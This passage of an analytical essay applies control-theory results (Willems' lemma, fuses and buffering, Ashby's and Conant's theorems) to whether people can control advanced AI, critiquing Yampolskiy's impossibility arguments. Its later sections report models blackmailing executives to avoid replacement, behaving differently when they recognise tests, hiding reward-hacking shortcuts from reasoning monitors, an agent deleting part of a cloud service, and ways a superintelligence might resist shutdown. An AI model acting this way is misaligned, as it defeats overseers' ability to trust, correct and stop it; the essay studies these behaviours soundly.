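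This method skips writing down a model, but it uses the same information. Willems and colleagues observed that when the histories are long enough, the record "completely specifies the laws of the system", so someone who has it could work out the equations. The lemma is therefore weaker evidence than Nussbaum's controller that people can control what they don't know. It does show that a few observations can be enough when the class of systems is narrow. Here, 23 samples are enough for a system with infinitely many possible states, whereas Moore's experimenter may need trillions of steps for a machine with eight states.

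The experimenter has to know the class from somewhere else. If the order is really 3, 10 steps require at least 25 samples, so a record of 23 no longer guarantees anything. The experimenter must also be free to vary the input, which may be dangerous with a power station or a patient.

### Noise and nonlinearity

The lemma assumes perfect measurements, and small errors can make its basic equation useless. Suppose the tank's last reading is 0.85° instead of 0.75°. The observer multiplies the unheated history from minute 0 to minute 1 by 0.375 and subtracts it from the unheated history from minute 3 to minute 4. This gives a history in which the tank warms from 0° to 0.1° without heat. Multiplying that history by 30 gives one in which the tank warms by 3° without heat.

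Engeln, Zieglmeier and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *Data-driven predictive control of nonlinear systems using weighted regularization*. With noisy data, combinations of recorded histories can produce any sequence, so requiring a plan to fit the record becomes "meaningless". The usual remedy is to penalise combinations that multiply the recorded histories by large numbers, as the false prediction for the tank does. This often works well, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty.

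More data can also reduce the effect of noise. In *Willems' Fundamental Lemma with Large Noisy Fragmented Dataset*, Kiani and Lagoa (2026) tested a method that averages over many separate experiments. They simulated a linear system with three state variables and two inputs, using histories of two steps. Without noise, 14 samples would have been enough, but with heavy noise they used 10,000 experiments of 30 samples each, or 300,000 samples. They did not show that this was the minimum. The calculation took about four seconds, so collecting the data would take more effort than processing it. The method also assumes that the user already knows the system's order.

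Nonlinear systems pose a different problem, because the sum of two possible histories may not itself be a possible history. For instance, water flows out of a full tank faster than out of a nearly empty one, so a record made at one level may give wrong predictions at another. Engeln and colleagues therefore favour recorded histories that began under conditions similar to the present ones. In a simulation with two connected tanks, their method performed as well as or better than methods that discard the less relevant data.

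They also proved that their controller can always find a plan that satisfies its limits. But the proof assumes that the recorded histories can be combined into any sequence, and under that assumption any plan fits the record. The tanks may therefore not behave as the plan predicts.

Stronger guarantees need stronger assumptions. *Tube-Based Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Systems With Noisy Data* (Wang, 2026) gives guarantees for systems that are linear at each moment but whose coefficients change. The method calculates how large its prediction errors could be and keeps the system at least that far from the permitted limits. For nonlinear systems in general, *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems with State-Dependent Representation* (2025) concludes that control directly from data "still remains an open problem". Many existing methods require the user to list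 the nonlinear terms that might appear, which is again prior knowledge of the system's class.

### Limiting what a system can affect

Another option is to leave the system alone and restrict its effects. A fuse melts when too much current flows through it, and a metal stop prevents a machine's arm from swinging too far. Neither device needs information about why the current rose or the arm moved.

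Suppose a sealed box can affect the outside only through some quantity, such as an electric current, and a device keeps that quantity within a certain range. If every value in the range leads to an acceptable outcome under all outside conditions that might occur, the outcome will be acceptable whatever is in the box. The device works without any limit on the number of the box's internal states or any test of its behaviour. For example, a fuse will blow when a lamp short-circuits after working properly a million times, just as it would with an ordinary faulty lamp. Ashby's law of requisite variety allows for this kind of regulation, which is called buffering.

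The designer needs to know about the connection instead. For a fuse, this includes the following:

- All the dangerous current must pass through it. A second cable that bypasses the fuse makes it useless.
- It must act quickly enough, and it must be able to interrupt the largest current that a fault could produce.
- The current it allows must be harmless. A 13-amp fuse on a 230-volt supply lets an appliance use about 3 kilowatts indefinitely, which is enough to start a fire.
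- Switching off must be safe. A blown fuse is a nuisance in a toaster but may be fatal in a ventilator.

A limit on the rate of flow may also fail to limit the total. A valve that never lets through more than a litre a minute can still overfill a 100-litre tank in less than two hours. Limiting the total directly is safer. If a drug pump's reservoir never holds more than a safe dose, no error in the pump's program can give the patient an overdose from one filling. But a nurse who refills the reservoir too soon removes this protection, so the limit depends on the nurse's routine as well as the pump.

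Some connections are as hard to understand as the box itself. A fuse limits the current that a fire alarm can draw, but not what a crowd does when the alarm rings. Limiting the alarm's effects would require knowing how people respond to it.

A boundary also can't make a box do anything useful. The pump with a small reservoir can't overdose the patient, but it may deliver no drug at all. Making the box work well still requires another method, such as trial and error, and a boundary can keep the errors tolerable while the regulator learns.

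Whether this combination works depends on what the system does when left alone. Suppose an error fades by itself, so that *x*′ = –*x* + *qu*, where *q* is 1 or –1, and a limiter keeps the controller's action *u* between –2 and 2. The controller can then experiment safely, because an error that starts below 2 can never rise above 2, even if the controller always pushes the wrong way.

The same limiter is dangerous if the error grows on its own, as in *x*′ = *x* + *qu*. Once the error exceeds 2, the strongest permitted action is too weak to reverse it. If *q* is –1 and the error starts at 1, the error passes 2 while Nussbaum's controller is still pushing the wrong way, and no controller under the same limit can then bring it back. If the sign of *q* had been known from the start, a controller could have kept the error from growing at all.

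## Arguments from these theorems about controlling AI

Several authors have applied these theorems to artificial intelligence, particularly to whether people could control a *superintelligence*, an AI system that outperforms people at practically every mental task. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded that people could not control one. He drew on more than a dozen fields and included Conant and Ashby's theorem in his evidence from control theory.

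Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit* control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for orders, and might stop at a gym because it thinks the passenger needs exercise. Yampolskiy argues that each kind trades some control for some safety, and that none guarantees both.

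Complete certainty is a high standard. He accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses, but analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

### Two meanings of "model"

Written out, Yampolskiy's argument from the 1970 theorem has four steps:

1. A successful regulator must have a model of the system it regulates.
2. So people can control a superintelligence only if they can model it.
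3. People can't model a superintelligence.
4. So people can't control one.

The theorem doesn't establish step 1, because it covers only optimal regulators that can respond to the system's exact state. "Model" also means different things in steps 1 and 3. In the theorem, a model is a rule that gives an action for each state, so an operator who always presses the same button has one. In step 3, a model is something that would let people foresee what the superintelligence will do.

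Yampolskiy supports step 3 with a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, but by definition no person is. At most, this rules out predicting every decision exactly. A weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster's moves will be legal and that the grandmaster will win, even without being able to predict the moves themselves. Yampolskiy grants that statistical prediction may do better than chance.

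The later paper *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* covers regulators that are good without being optimal, but it guarantees only that an observer *can* attribute a model to a good regulator. People who succeeded in controlling a superintelligence would satisfy this theorem whether or not they understood the superintelligence, so the theorem doesn't support step 1.

### Variety, errors and contradictory orders

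Yampolskiy also uses the law of requisite variety. He argues that a superintelligence would need an almost unlimited range of responses to act safely in the real world, and that nobody can control a system with such a range. But one response can cover many situations, as when a bank refuses all payments above £500.

He concludes that "unrestricted intelligence can't be controlled and restricted intelligence can't outperform". The second half is false as a general statement, since chess programs can do nothing except choose legal moves and still beat every human player. It is more plausible for a general assistant, which is useful largely because it can do many things.

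He also quotes Ashby's remark that an error-controlled regulator can never be fully efficient. Integral controllers show that this matters less in the long run, but it is more worrying when the first error is fatal. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out Yampolskiy's case from an interview as a list of premises, one of which is that existential risks allow no second chance. If that is right, trial and error can't be the main method, as Ashby's example of the homeostat and the powerful spring suggested.

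The same list compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. But software without dangerous bugs, unlike perpetual motion, violates no law of physics. Lasting safety also doesn't require zero risk. A constant 1% risk of catastrophe each year leaves only a 37% chance of getting through a century, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk over all future time is less than 2%. The hard question is whether anyone could keep reducing the risk from a system that modifies itself. If such a system could store parts of its code elsewhere, as the list assumes, there is good reason to doubt guarantees that depend on inspecting the program once.

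Yampolskiy's proof that explicit control is impossible uses the order "Disobey!". A machine that obeys this order thereby disobeys it, and vice versa. This is true of any machine, regardless of its intelligence. Similarly, a thermostat can't keep a room both above 20°C and below 10°C, but this doesn't show that thermostats are uncontrollable.

Yampolskiy also relies on Rice's theorem, according to which no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Engineers can avoid this limit by designing a particular program that they know how to check. He accepts this in theory but doubts that it will happen. He notes that about 100 of the 10,000 people at a leading AI conference might attend its safety workshop. Assuming that safety researchers are ten times as productive as others, he estimates at most a 9% chance that the first general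 AI will come from them. This estimate treats every attendee as a separate builder, although large companies develop the leading systems. Even a carelessly built system is one particular program, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent people from proving things about it.

### A survey that weakens the argument

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, are more cautious. They list more than 40 results and rate how well each has been proved. They also note that the 1970 theorem concerns optimal control, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. This removes the support for step 1 of the argument Yampolskiy made a year earlier.

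| Result | Rating in the survey | What an argument about AI still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Good regulator theorem | proved | a reason why overseers must be optimal |
| Law of requisite variety | proved, under perfect information and infinite speed | a count of the situations that need different responses |
| Unpredictability of superhuman AI | proved, but not rigorously, with a query about the definition of "superhuman" | a reason why control requires exact prediction |
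| Impossibility of interrupting an AI | not proved, except under limited assumptions | a proof that covers realistic systems |
| Uncontrollability of AI | proved, but not rigorously, and "under degenerate conditions" | conditions that overseers would actually face |

The law of requisite variety still holds as a limit when its conditions aren't met, because a slow or badly informed regulator can only do worse. The rating of the last result matters more than these conditions, because that result is Yampolskiy's own conclusion from 2020.

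Brcic and Yampolskiy mistakenly write in their survey that nobody can control a system's state without *observability*, the ability to work out its internal state from its inputs and outputs. In control theory, controllability and observability are separate properties. Someone with a reliable switch for each of two lamps can turn both off, even if one lamp is out of sight. Similarly, an overseer with a reliable off switch can stop an AI system without knowing what it is doing. Observability doesn't settle whether the switch would stay reliable.

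Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that results about the limits of deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. This conclusion is reasonable, and much weaker than the claim that people can't control advanced AI.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin, Chiodo, Müller and Snell, defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. According to the paper, the decision-maker must have a good model of the environment, including how it changes over time, because they cannot judge the effects of their actions without one.

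The paper cites the 1970 theorem for this requirement, but the theorem doesn't support it. A thermostat, the paper's recurring example, has no such model. Still, the requirement makes sense for a person or organisation that keeps setting new goals. Wentworth's theorem and the work of Richens and colleagues support it better, because they show how varied goals can force an agent to keep information that a device with one purpose could discard. Even these theorems have conditions, such as near-optimal performance, that few organisations meet.

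For AI, this suggests that what overseers need to know depends on what they want to control. Directing a system towards any of a hundred long-term goals would require them to know a great deal about how it responds to instructions, whereas preventing it from spending more than £500 mainly requires them to know about the bank account.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also argues that nobody needs control at every level. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. The paper's other example is the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments but had five ruptured. But people can lose control because of AI far less capable than a superintelligence. The paper reports that in December 2025 an AI agent inadvertently deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud computing service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Limiting the agent's permissions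 might have prevented this, even if nobody could have predicted what it would do.

Wang and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson from Ashby than Yampolskiy does. They write that people can learn enough to control a system by probing its inputs and outputs, and that a rich enough record can replace knowledge of its structure, provided the probes distinguish the system's possible responses. This condition is demanding, since Moore's second theorem shows that no finite experiment can do this for a completely unknown machine. They advise software agents to start with exploratory actions that take little effort and carry little risk, and to treat documentation as a hypothesis. This is sensible as long as the actions really are that easy and safe.

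### How a language model differs from Ashby's box

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its *weights*, often billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Unlike Ashby's experimenter, the developer can read every weight, copy the model and restart it from the same state as often as necessary.

Copying a model largely removes the problem of states that occur only once. Ashby's observer could try only one input at state *g*, but a developer can try different inputs on separate copies of a model. Someone with a copy can also predict the model's next answer exactly by running the copy with the same input and random numbers. Contrary to Yampolskiy's proof, that person doesn't have to be as capable as the model.

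Restarting also changes which hidden faults are possible. If a model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, it can't count a million conversations and then start behaving differently, as Moore's impostor lamp could. But it might behave differently whenever it reads a particular phrase, which makes it more like Moore's combination lock. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and parts of words could receive 10⁵⁰ different messages only ten items long.

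These advantages shrink when the model works as an agent. Any notes it saves act as a memory, so a counter becomes possible again. Restarting the model doesn't restore a file it has deleted or retrieve an email it has sent.

A language model can also remain mostly unexplained even when an observer has access to its weights. The weights and the program that runs them determine everything the model does, but a list of billions of numbers doesn't show which patterns matter. Ashby made a similar point about an astronomer with volumes of star trajectories.

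### What auditors gain from the weights

An auditor who can only query a model gets the kind of record that Ashby described. The 3/*N* limit on the failure rate after *N* clean trials is useful for common faults, but it helps little in finding a rare phrase that changes the model's behaviour.

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. With the model's weights, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and so search for harmful responses more efficiently than by guessing. The auditor can also examine the model's internal activity, or train it further to see what abilities emerge. They also wanted auditors to have information about the training data and the development process.

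In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether access to a model's weights and training data helps investigators discover its objective. They trained a model to seek high ratings from the automated graders that score models during training, even by exploiting the graders' mistakes. One supposed mistake was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered it, but the team that could only query the model did not.

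This result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but four teams are a small sample. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed. Someone who finds a suspicious document in the training data may hardly need the weights.

Developers already combine several kinds of access. *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of Google's safety report on the model of that name, lists "introspection probes" among the safeguards that operate while the model is in use, along with text classifiers and monitoring of the model's written reasoning. None of this provides a complete guarantee. A search that uses the weights and finds nothing is better evidence than an equally long series of guesses, but it may still have missed the one phrase that matters.

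### When a model recognises the test

Tests are less informative if a model can recognise them and behaves differently when it does. Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic found signs of this in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They gave models control of email accounts in fictional companies, where a model could sometimes blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. In one experiment they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the cases where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested.

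The gap is large, but Lynch and colleagues sorted the cases by the model's own statements afterwards. They did not assign the belief at random, so something else may have influenced both the statement and the behaviour. The situation was also contrived, so 55.1% is not an estimate of how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

More recent models may be better at recognising tests. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) examines awareness of evaluations together with deliberate underperformance. Mowshowitz reports that this awareness is much higher in Argon, but that the evidence about its effect is mixed. In reasoning he quotes, the model rejects a deceptive action because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". This refusal may not show what the model would do if it did not expect to be observed.

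Even imperfect recognition of tests can mislead an auditor. Suppose a model fails in 1% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. Out of 1,000 tests, only about 50 provide information about its ordinary behaviour. The model has a 60% chance of passing all 50. The auditor would then put the failure rate below 0.3%, when it is 1%. If the auditor knew which 50 tests the model had not recognised, the correct upper limit would be about 6%.

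The 3/*N* limit applies only when tests resemble the cases of interest. A model that can tell the two apart violates that condition rather than creating a new kind of impossibility. Auditors can make tests more realistic, or sample from real use if they can detect failures there in time. Running a copy of the model on an actual request helps in the same way, but the copy predicts the original's answer only if it receives everything the original receives, including any clues that the request is real.

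### Training that spoiled its own signal

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of trouble. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on a training run that shows how a regulator can damage this source of information. The model could take shortcuts that satisfied the grader without doing the task as intended, and the training put direct pressure on its written reasoning.

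Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Solution features associated with shortcuts also became 26% more common. Anyone judging the training by the model's words would have seen a large improvement, while its behaviour was probably getting worse.

If those features rose in proportion to the shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model took without mentioning them would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall is in the frequency of words related to shortcuts, so the model may also have discussed the shortcuts it still mentioned more briefly or vaguely.

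The run was small and not part of any released model. But the report also describes a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, and discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall.

Ashby's error-controlled regulator loses information because it succeeds in removing the error, but here the regulator lost information while the error remained. Similarly, a heater next to a thermostat's sensor would produce a warm reading in a cold room. This problem is avoidable. According to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. This protects the monitoring signal from one known cause of damage, but it doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning is complete. Mowshowitz adds that Argon can often evade monitoring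 of its reasoning when motivated, although its performance on hard tasks then suffers.

### Limits on harm instead of full prediction

More optimistic authors can reply that overseers don't need to predict everything an AI system will do, as long as they can limit the harm. Suppose a company gives an agent a prepaid card with £500 on it and no other way to pay. The company can be confident that the agent won't spend more than £500, even if it has no idea what the agent will buy. None of the theorems rules out this kind of limit. Yampolskiy even allows that people could trade some capability for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial and pose only limited risk.

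He doesn't think this is enough when humanity's survival is at stake, because he sees "no such thing as partial safety" in that case. This is a judgement about what risk is acceptable, not a consequence of the theorems. By the same standard, other protections against extinction, such as tracking asteroids, would also be insufficient, since none offers complete certainty.

A stronger objection is that a capable system might get around the limit. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers several ways people might still intervene after a superintelligence exists, including withholding resources, blocking its access to weapons and switching it off. The paper finds none of them promising, because a superintelligence could obtain resources without human help, gain access to weapons by hacking, and prepare for a shutdown attempt.

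No theorem about regulators establishes these predictions about what such a system could do, but they show what the optimists' reply assumes. The prepaid card limits the agent's spending only if the agent can't open another account, persuade an employee to pay, or sign a contract in the company's name. To rule these out, the company needs to know about its bank, staff and legal procedures, and about the agent's abilities. That is still much less than it would need to predict every action, but it becomes harder to know as the agent becomes more capable and the company gives it more to do.
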